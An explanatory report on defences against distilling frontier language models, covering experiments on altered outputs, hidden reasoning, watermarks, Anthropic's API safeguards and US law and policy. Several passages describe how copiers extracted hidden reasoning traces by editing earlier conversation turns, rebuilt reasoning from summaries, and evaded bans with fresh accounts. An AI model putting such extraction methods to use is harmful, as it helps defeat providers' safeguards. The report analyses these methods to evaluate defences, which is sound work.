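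### Nine defences tested on the same answers

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared defences that change a model's answers. The teacher, an open model with 14 billion weights called Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts about mathematics, programming and general tasks. Jiang then applied nine defences to those answers: three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of deliberately wrong answers, two length limits, and removing all the working. Jiang trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on each version.

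The table shows the results for the strongest version of each defence. The last column gives the score of the teacher's own answers after the change, which shows what customers would lose.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78% |
| Paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
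| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 13% |

Deliberately wrong answers did far more harm to customers than to the copy. At the highest rate of wrong answers, the original model's mathematics score fell by about 18 points and the copy's by only about one. Jiang's test may overstate even that small effect on the copy, because the simulated copier didn't check the answers and discard the wrong ones, as a real company probably would.

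Paraphrasing made no consistent difference at any strength, because a reworded solution still contains the same steps. It also broke some of the teacher's programs, lowering the teacher's programming score by 9–12%. Across all nine defences and three tests, the only student score to fall by more than 7% was in mathematics, after Jiang removed the working. The student's programming score showed no similar drop, probably because a finished program already contains the logic.

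The mathematics result may exaggerate the effect of hiding the working, though. Jiang removed the working after the teacher had finished its response, so the final answers should have stayed just as accurate. Instead, the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which suggests that the process also removed or garbled many of the answers. If so, the student's low score is partly due to training on damaged answers.

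A second problem could make the other defences look worse than they are. Jiang compared each student with one trained on the unaltered answers, but not with the same model before this training. That model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already good at these tasks. If it learned little from the unaltered answers, even a perfect defence would appear to fail, because there would be almost no learning to prevent.

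### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give API customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Anthropic's test suggests that this makes a copy worse but far from useless. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's Chinese news summary of an October 2026 Anthropic post, reports that the company trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

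Further training might close that gap. Most tests of defences measure the student right after it trains on the teacher's answers, but a commercial developer would usually go on to reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had included this step, so they added it.

The first experiments used open models, whose full reasoning traces are visible. One student model with 3 billion weights trained on a teacher's full traces, and another trained on rough reconstructions of the reasoning, based only on summaries and final answers. The second student did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning the two were about equally good at hard mathematics. The reconstructions could differ from the hidden text as long as they taught the student enough to solve some harder problems, which reinforcement learning then taught it to solve more reliably.

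The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For these models, the researchers could compare the reconstructions with real traces, which they had obtained through a weakness they reported to the providers. Google had already fixed that weakness in Gemini, so the researchers had no full traces from Gemini Flash 3.6 for comparison, but they expected the same result.

These experiments covered only mathematics and fairly small student models, and the researchers avoided the providers' strongest models. Anthropic's comparison used programming tasks, where the full reasoning may help a student more. However, Javaheri and colleagues point out that when Anthropic tested defences for its August 2026 risk report, it didn't train the students further with reinforcement learning. If its comparison for Opus 4.8 also left out this step, a real copier might lose less than the 8.6 points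 Anthropic found.

Summaries can still make more work for a copier, who has to process them before training. They also help prevent leaks of sensitive data, because a raw trace may contain passwords or access keys that the model has memorised.

### Answers designed to teach badly

Antidistillation sampling steers the teacher towards tokens that should make a student learn badly. Libon and colleagues had already shown that it is much weaker against an attacker who can make extra calls. Javaheri and colleagues found another way the original tests had made it look too strong.

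The teacher model had 1.5 billion weights and the student 0.5 billion. The researchers tried three strengths of the defence, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. The student learned less from the altered answers than from normal ones. But after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with the student trained on normal answers. They also did better than a student given reinforcement learning without seeing the teacher's answers, so training on the altered answers still helped.

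Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, but it made the model 86% less accurate, and a provider offering such a model would soon lose its customers. Javaheri and colleagues thought providers would probably not accept even a 10% loss of accuracy.

The milder settings failed because the student still sometimes found a correct approach, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. Suppose a defence cuts the student's chance of solving a problem from 40% to 10%. In 16 independent attempts, the student still has an 81% chance of solving it at least once. To get that figure below 2%, the defence would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.1%, and few defences could do this without ruining the answers for other users.

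Another approach, proposed by Ma and colleagues (2026), rewrites the reasoning but leaves the final answer unchanged. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, PART, which reorders the intermediate conclusions in a reasoning trace. This keeps the information in the trace but makes its logic harder for a student model to follow.

Rewriting of this kind could affect customers very little, since most of them need only the answer. Jiang's results for paraphrasing give some reason to doubt this, but they aren't conclusive, because reordering an argument changes more than its wording. The method is also of limited use to the largest providers, because it works only when customers can see a trace.

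### Marks that survive copying

A provider can also put a watermark in its answers that a model trained on them will pick up. This could help the provider prove copying later, though it doesn't prevent it. Many watermarks make a model choose certain words slightly more often. A copier can often remove such a watermark by rewording the answers before training, without losing the knowledge in them.

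Yang and colleagues tried marking a model's behaviour by instructing a teacher model with 70 billion parameters to end its answers with a follow-up question about the user's situation. They then trained 63 small student models from three model families under various conditions, and had another model judge more than 35,000 of their answers. Human reviewers checked a sample of the judgements and mostly agreed.

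| Student family | Unmarked training data | Mark in about a fifth of the data | Mark requested in every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.0% | 15.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo | 0.7% | 32.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen | 1.7% | 16.0% | 41.1% |

The percentages show how often students asked the follow-up question without being told to. Even the weaker mark is easy to detect. A provider that asked a suspected Qwen copy 100 questions would expect about 16 follow-up questions, compared with about two from a student trained without the mark.

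The mark also didn't seem to annoy people. Twenty volunteers talked to marked and unmarked versions of a model, and the versions' average ratings differed by at most 0.22 points on a five-point scale. A study this small might have missed a small effect.

It would be much harder to use the mark as evidence against a company. The students had not yet been trained to act as assistants, so they almost never asked follow-up questions on their own, whereas commercial assistants often do. A company could also say that its model had picked up the habit from conversations other people had posted online. A rarer habit would be better evidence, but customers might find it stranger.

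Yang and colleagues tested rewording the prompts, and much of the mark usually survived. They didn't test editing the answers, which a commercial copier might do anyway while cleaning its data.

### Anthropic's protections for reasoning

Anthropic now combines summaries with several measures that make the full trace harder to obtain. Its API encrypts each trace before sending it to the customer, whose software returns it with the next request so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic says distillation campaigns commonly altered the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal the trace. Under a system called preserved thinking, the API checks whether anything before the trace has changed. If it has, the API returns an error or drops the trace, depending on the customer's settings.

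The check applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts. But on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts. Several recent models also accept a trace only from the account that created it or from a linked one, so copiers can't easily continue from a new account after a ban.

Honest developers edit conversations too. Their software may shorten a long history to save money, add a reminder or change the list of available tools. They may now have to rewrite that software or let the API drop the traces, which can greatly increase the output tokens they pay for. Anthropic warns that developers with older accounts might not notice the problem, because their own tests produce no errors. If they distribute the software, users with newer accounts will see the errors first.

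Anthropic also uses a classifier, a model that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. According to 许, it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. Even that rate can affect many people. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a programming job that took 50 requests would have almost a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block.

The share of blocked requests that are legitimate depends on how rare copying is. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, and the classifier catches 90% of these. Out of a million requests, it would correctly block 900 and wrongly block about 1,000, so more than half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with error rates this low. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive for copiers, but honest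 customers also have to pay when the classifier wrongly blocks their requests.

Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. Quick bans matter because a copier needs time to collect data. At its reported peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts. At that pace, an account that lasted two hours would collect only about 70 exchanges, and maintaining the daily total would take roughly 42,000 new accounts a day. A copier could send requests faster from each account, but the account would then be easier to spot.

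Javaheri and colleagues also think that looking for patterns across many requests is more promising than altering each answer. In September, they believed that providers were mostly detecting campaigns after the fact. Bans within two hours would be a clear improvement, although 许 reports that speed only for some accounts.

A blunter method is to refuse a whole subject. Claude Fable 5 does this with cybersecurity, the skill that Zhipu reportedly gave up trying to copy. Javaheri and colleagues consider this a sensible trade-off for a dangerous subject. Refusal wouldn't work for ordinary programming, because that is one of the main things customers pay for.

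### What fell by 90 to 99%

In October, Anthropic reported a fall of around 90 to 99% in the hidden reasoning that distillers extracted. According to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

A 90% fall would leave copiers with ten times as much data as a 99% fall. If they had been collecting 10 billion tokens of reasoning a month, they would get 1 billion after a 90% fall and 100 million after a 99% fall. A billion tokens is several times the 150 million that Gudibande and colleagues used in their largest imitation experiments.

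The figure also covers only extracted reasoning tokens. A copier that stopped trying to extract hidden reasoning could still collect Claude's final answers, the programs it wrote and the actions it took with tools, all of which are useful for training.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, which could make the fall look larger than it was. Suppose copiers used to take 100 million tokens a month by methods Anthropic knew about. Its new defences reduce this to 5 million, but copiers get another 20 million by a new method it hasn't noticed. Anthropic would report a 95% fall when the real fall was 75%. Some copiers may also have switched to other companies' models, which would help Anthropic without reducing copying overall.

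The figure is still useful evidence. Anthropic can see its own traffic better than anyone else, and blocking a method that copiers relied on could plausibly have a large and sudden effect. But the company also wants to persuade customers, investors and the government that its models are hard to copy. The figure covers what copiers collected in the first weeks after the changes, before they had much time to adapt, and it doesn't measure how much worse their models became.

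According to 许, Anthropic says its defences have also cost it meaningful revenue, because it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At $15 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $15 million, about 0.02% of Anthropic's estimated annual revenue. Turning these customers away therefore seems affordable for Anthropic, but it could be harder for a small provider or a reseller. Anthropic has urged other companies to adopt similar defences, since copiers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

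OpenAI and Google have taken some of the same steps, including summaries, tighter APIs and, at Google, the early fix for Gemini's exposed traces. Neither company appears to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's, so outsiders can't tell which provider's defences work best.

### Should providers alter answers on purpose?

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI made three recommendations to American AI companies:

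- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business.
- "Subtly alter" the answers sent to suspected copiers, so that they gain less from them.
- Compare findings with other model providers, cloud platforms and services that resell access, because copiers spread their requests across many of them.

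The first and third recommendations largely describe what Anthropic says it already does. The second is more controversial. Its main advantage is secrecy. A copier that gets a refusal knows that the provider has detected the account and can move to another one, whereas a copier that gets an altered answer may keep paying for bad data or have to spend more on checking everything it collects.

The same secrecy can harm an honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects. Someone who gets a refusal can complain or use another model, but someone who gets a subtly faulty program may install it. A provider that wrongly suspected 0.1% of 10 million honest requests a day would send out 10,000 altered answers daily.

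A correctly identified account can also serve innocent people, for example if it belongs to a reseller whose customers include students and ordinary programmers as well as copiers. If Anthropic had altered the replies that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed on to their own customers, it would have given worse answers to people who didn't know they were using Claude.

Researchers would be at particular risk of receiving altered answers. Someone who tests a model on thousands of questions may open a new account and send automated requests as fast as the API allows, behaviour that closely matches the advisory's warning signs. The altered answers could distort published results, including those about the model's safety, without the researcher or readers knowing.

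The benefits are also doubtful, since the copiers reportedly check their data for tampering. Errors subtle enough to pass a copier's checks would probably go unnoticed by most customers too.

A provider could give suspected copiers correct answers with shorter explanations or less of the reasoning. This would do much less harm than wrong answers when the suspicion was mistaken. "Subtly alter" could mean either approach. Wrong answers gave so little protection in Jiang's tests that the risk of sending them to honest customers is hard to justify.

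### Few tests on live services

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The November 2026 survey by Zhou and colleagues included 52 studies of attacks, 50 of defences and 18 that measured or compared existing systems. In those studies, tests on production services were less than half as common for defences as for attacks.

The survey covers all kinds of security for language-model services, not just protection against copying. The largest group of studies, 44.2%, concerned whether a model follows its rules, for example when a user tries to trick it into giving forbidden advice. The result therefore doesn't measure exactly how often researchers test defences against distillation on real services.

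The imbalance exists partly because anyone with an account can try an attack, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that only the provider could install 30 of the 50 defences. An outsider who invents a new way to alter a model's answers can't try it on Claude and has to use an open model on a private server. Providers can test these defences on their own services, but they have reason not to publish the details, since copiers would read them too.

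This makes it hard to compare defences with attacks. Javaheri and colleagues could use real summaries from three companies to show that hidden reasoning still leaked, but Jiang and Yang had to imagine how a provider would use their defences and how copiers would respond. A defence that fails on a small model may work better on a large one, and success in the laboratory may not hold against a company that keeps trying to copy a model for months.

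Providers could improve the evidence on how well their defences work by letting trusted outsiders test them, as OpenAI did when it allowed researchers to attack its API in 2023. Testers could try to train a student model through the protected service, compare it with one trained on unprotected outputs, and report the difference without publishing how the defence worked.

### What customers and researchers lose

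Each restriction also limits customers who never intended to copy a model. Without log-probabilities and logit bias, for example, they have less control over a model's wording and fewer ways to detect unannounced changes to the model.

Hidden reasoning also makes models harder to study. Researchers who want to know whether a model's reasoning matches its actions have to work from a summary that another model wrote, which may leave out the part they need.

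Identity checks affect people before they can send any requests. AI News reports that Anthropic has tightened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and startups. These accounts attract copiers because they can provide cheaper or easier access. But students and new companies may have the most trouble proving who they are, and security researchers may have good reasons to keep their work private.

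A provider could reduce these drawbacks by giving approved researchers more access, including full reasoning traces. It would have to vet applicants carefully, because people trying to copy the model would have a strong reason to pose as researchers.

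## Contracts, law and government action

A company that trains a rival model on Claude's answers breaks its contract with Anthropic, if it has one. It is much less clear whether the company has also committed theft in the legal sense, and no American court appears to have decided a case about training on a closed language model's outputs. The answer affects the penalty a copier can expect. A company that expects only to lose some accounts can largely ignore the law, but one that might lose access to American chips has to take it seriously.

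### What the terms forbid

*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, from the newsletter legallayer, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI among the providers whose terms bar customers from using outputs to build a competing model. Unauthorised distillation also violates Google's terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). These bans depend on how the customer uses the output, so a programmer can put Claude's code into a shopping website, but a competitor can't put the same code into its training set.

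A provider can enforce its terms without going to court by closing the customer's account. Recovering money is much harder, partly because the provider has to prove a loss. If MiniMax paid $390,000 for its 13 million answers, Anthropic or a reseller earned that money. To prove a loss, Anthropic would have to show that it lost sales because MiniMax's model was trained on Claude's answers, which would be very hard to do from outside MiniMax.

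An American court's judgment is also of little use against a company with no American assets, unless a court in the company's own country agrees to enforce it.

A contract also binds only the people who accepted it. A copier that buys from a reseller may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms, and the reseller may be little more than a website and a set of false names. Someone who trains on answers that other people posted online, as Gudibande and colleagues did, may not have agreed to any terms either.

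### Copyright and the ROSS ruling

Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the ideas or methods in it. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, from Monash University in Australia, compares distillation to reverse engineering, because the copier studies how a model behaves without seeing its code or weights. The article calls contract law "the real battleground".

A provider's best reply is that the copier does reproduce wording, because it stores millions of complete answers to train on, even if the finished student model never repeats one. In the United States, such copying can still be legal as fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, among other things.

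In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing legal research service (*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, The Rio Times, 2026). The ruling seems at first to help providers, because ROSS, like a company that distils Claude, had used a competitor's product to train its own.

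But the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training a chatbot is fair use. Two California judges ruled for AI companies on that question in June 2025, although one said such copying will often be illegal.

A provider would also have to own a copyright in its model's answers before fair use became relevant. Unlike Westlaw's summaries, which people wrote, Claude's answers are written by a model. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. If anyone contributed enough to an answer to count as its author, it would more likely be the customer than Anthropic.

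This is probably the main obstacle to a copyright claim. A provider that got past it would still face the fair-use defence, which American developers could find awkward to attack because they rely on it themselves. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, examines both obstacles.

### Can a company steal a secret from answers on sale?

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act treats theft, bribery and misrepresentation as improper ways to obtain a secret. It expressly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions.

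legallayer argues that distillation in breach of a provider's terms loses this protection. Someone who buys a machine can take it apart at home, but an API customer never owns the model and receives its answers only on certain conditions. On this view, a customer who knowingly breaks those conditions can't claim to be reverse engineering, and one who also gets around access controls has used improper means. The argument is strongest against companies that opened accounts under false names, because that is misrepresentation.

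Trade-secret law could also apply to some copiers that never accepted the provider's terms and so are not bound by them. A company that buys a secret from a reseller can be liable if it knows, or should know, that the reseller obtained it improperly.

The provider would still have to identify the secret. Anthropic sells Claude's ordinary answers to the public, so it would struggle to argue that the answers are secret. Its weights are secret, but a copier can imitate Claude without learning any of them. A court might also worry that if breaking a seller's terms made reverse engineering theft, any company could outlaw reverse engineering of its products by adding a sentence to its terms.

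Hidden reasoning traces fit the law much better. A company that tricked Claude into revealing them would be taking something that Anthropic had clearly tried to keep secret through encryption and blocking. The same would be true of someone who recovered a model's last layer without permission. Providers that hide their models' reasoning may therefore strengthen their legal position as well as make the models harder to copy.

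### False accounts and computer-misuse law

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. Breaking a website's rules usually doesn't violate the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a police database in return for money had not violated it, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. By the same reasoning, a customer with a genuine account doesn't violate the act by training a model on the API's answers.

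A provider would have a better case against someone who came back after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), another federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a written demand to stop. The company had also got around Facebook's attempt to block it. A copier that replaces its banned accounts with new ones under false names does something similar.

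The provider would have to prove that the same company controlled the old and new accounts, even if that company used a reseller or was in a country that wouldn't help.

The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, says the hacking and trade-secret laws are probably not enough to stop large, coordinated campaigns linked to a state. Enforcing them may be a bigger problem than their wording. Suppose a provider had a 40% chance of winning $50 million in court and, if it won, a 5% chance of collecting it. The expected penalty would be $1 million, too little to deter a company that spends more than $100 million a year on computing power.

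### What Washington has done

A government can punish a foreign company without winning a lawsuit or finding its money, by cutting it off from American suppliers and banks. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that only government action can make copying expensive enough to stop it. So far, the US government has mostly announced plans and gathered information:

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it involves | Latest known status |
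|---|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4 | April | Sharing information, helping companies coordinate, developing best practices, exploring penalties | Government policy, but not a binding rule |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | April | A public list of copiers and optional sanctions | Approved by a House committee, not yet law in mid-November |
| Presidential memo NSPM-11 | June | Orders to protect frontier models from foreign theft | Signed |
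| Bipartisan bill on distillation | October | Guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency | Proposed |

The April memo came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and is not an executive order. The administration announced no sanctions with it, as The Next Web noted. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about distillation and sent a formal message to Beijing. Uren thought the plan was reasonable but similar to measures that had failed to stop Chinese intellectual-property theft over the previous 20 years. He was most disappointed that the memo didn't mention stronger controls on chip exports, which he considered the government's most effective tool.

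Neither the June memo nor the October bill would directly punish anyone who copies a model. The memo mainly concerned the military's use of AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bill would also bring companies together to discuss cyber defence.

Companies could detect more campaigns if they shared information, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began doing so in April through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But they worry that sharing too much with competitors could break antitrust law. Just Security recommends official guidance like a 2014 statement in which US regulators assured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks.

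### The model-theft bill

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" or sold access through fraudulent accounts. The department would publish a list of the attackers, and the president could freeze their American assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

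Officials would also vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, which restricts American companies' exports to the foreign organisations on it. In the bill as introduced, this vote covers only attacks that occur after the State Department finishes its assessment. Officials would have to vote within 210 days of the bill becoming law, so if the assessment took the full 180 days, they would have only 30 days of new attacks to consider. They could still punish earlier campaigns through asset freezes or existing powers.

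The bill defines an attack broadly. Unauthorised extraction counts if it involves false credentials, gets around access controls, or violates terms that forbid customers to train another model on the outputs. Officials can infer the purpose of requests from their number and pattern. The bill covers attackers from any foreign country, not just China or Russia, so a Canadian company that used its real name and paid full price could qualify if it broke the provider's terms. The bill does not cover American companies that do the same thing.

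The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill in principle but objects to this reliance on terms of service. Providers write those terms, so they could change what counts as an attack by changing a contract. Requiring deception as well as a breach would solve most of this problem and would still cover the campaigns Anthropic has described.

The bill would allow sanctions but not require them. Just Security considers this an advantage because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped copying. But the threat works only if companies believe the government might carry it out, and the government's record with the Entity List gives them some reason to doubt that.

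### Sanctions on hold

An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025. Stan reported in June that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing (*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). The panel apparently considered these companies national security risks, possibly for reasons unrelated to distillation. China's foreign ministry objected to the use of the list, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The newspaper reported in September that China had vowed countermeasures after the American advisory on distillation.

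As of late November 2026, the US government doesn't appear to have publicly sanctioned any company for distillation. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging it, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, to put the accused companies on the Entity List. The Commerce Department did issue a rule that month, but it was meant to close a loophole concerning AI chips, according to Dille (2026) in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

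The US government may not need a new law. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the American think tank IAPS, points to the Entity List and to the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions over significant theft of trade secrets. The act would be easier to use if officials could show that copiers had extracted hidden reasoning and not just ordinary answers. The United States has already sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, whose case involved copied documents.

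Sanctions would burden American companies too. Cloud providers would have to check their customers more carefully, and companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could keep using them. Sanctions also could not easily stop copied abilities from spreading, because other developers can learn from a model once its weights are public.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions. That seems sensible for measures that would affect many honest customers. The case for acting against resellers that use stolen credit cards is much simpler, because it doesn't depend on how much distillation improved anyone's model.

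### The charge of inconsistency

On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department supported OpenAI in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. It called OpenAI's training on their work "exceedingly transformative" and argued that it was fair use. A week later, three federal agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that the government can't consistently hold both positions. *The Fair Use Paradox* (Willems, 2025) had made a similar point about the developers, arguing that the better they defend training on other people's writing, the more they weaken their case against distillation.

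The charge of hypocrisy is strong against anyone who says that learning from another company's outputs is theft in itself. A novelist's years of work might become training data without permission, while a distiller at least usually pays for the answers. If training on the novel is fair because the model learns from it without reproducing it, the same argument should apply to a model trained on Claude's outputs.

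Providers can reply that their customers agreed not to build competing models, whereas most authors had no contract with OpenAI. This difference is real but smaller than it seems, because many publishers' websites also have terms that restrict copying, and developers have not always respected them. The reply also doesn't apply to copiers who never accepted the provider's terms.

A better reply is that using fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic says the Chinese companies did, would be deceptive and wrong even if anyone were free to train on the answers. The same principle applies to American developers. Anthropic, which reached a settlement over pirated books, would be consistent if it accepted that training can be fair even when the way a company gets its data is not. This reply justifies complaints about false accounts, but it doesn't establish a general right to stop others from learning from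 Claude.

The White House and Anthropic also argue that copied models can lack the originals' safeguards. In the April memo, Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, as ASIS International reports. Missing safeguards could justify government action if the models were dangerous enough, but they don't show that anyone stole anything. A company could create the same danger by developing the same abilities independently and releasing them without safeguards. A copier would still have broken its contract even if it added good safeguards.

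The Justice Department's brief also warned that strict copyright rules would help foreign competitors who don't have to follow them. A government that wants to protect the American lead in AI can consistently support OpenAI against publishers and Anthropic against Alibaba. But this argument rests on national interest and contains no principle about ownership that other countries would have to accept.
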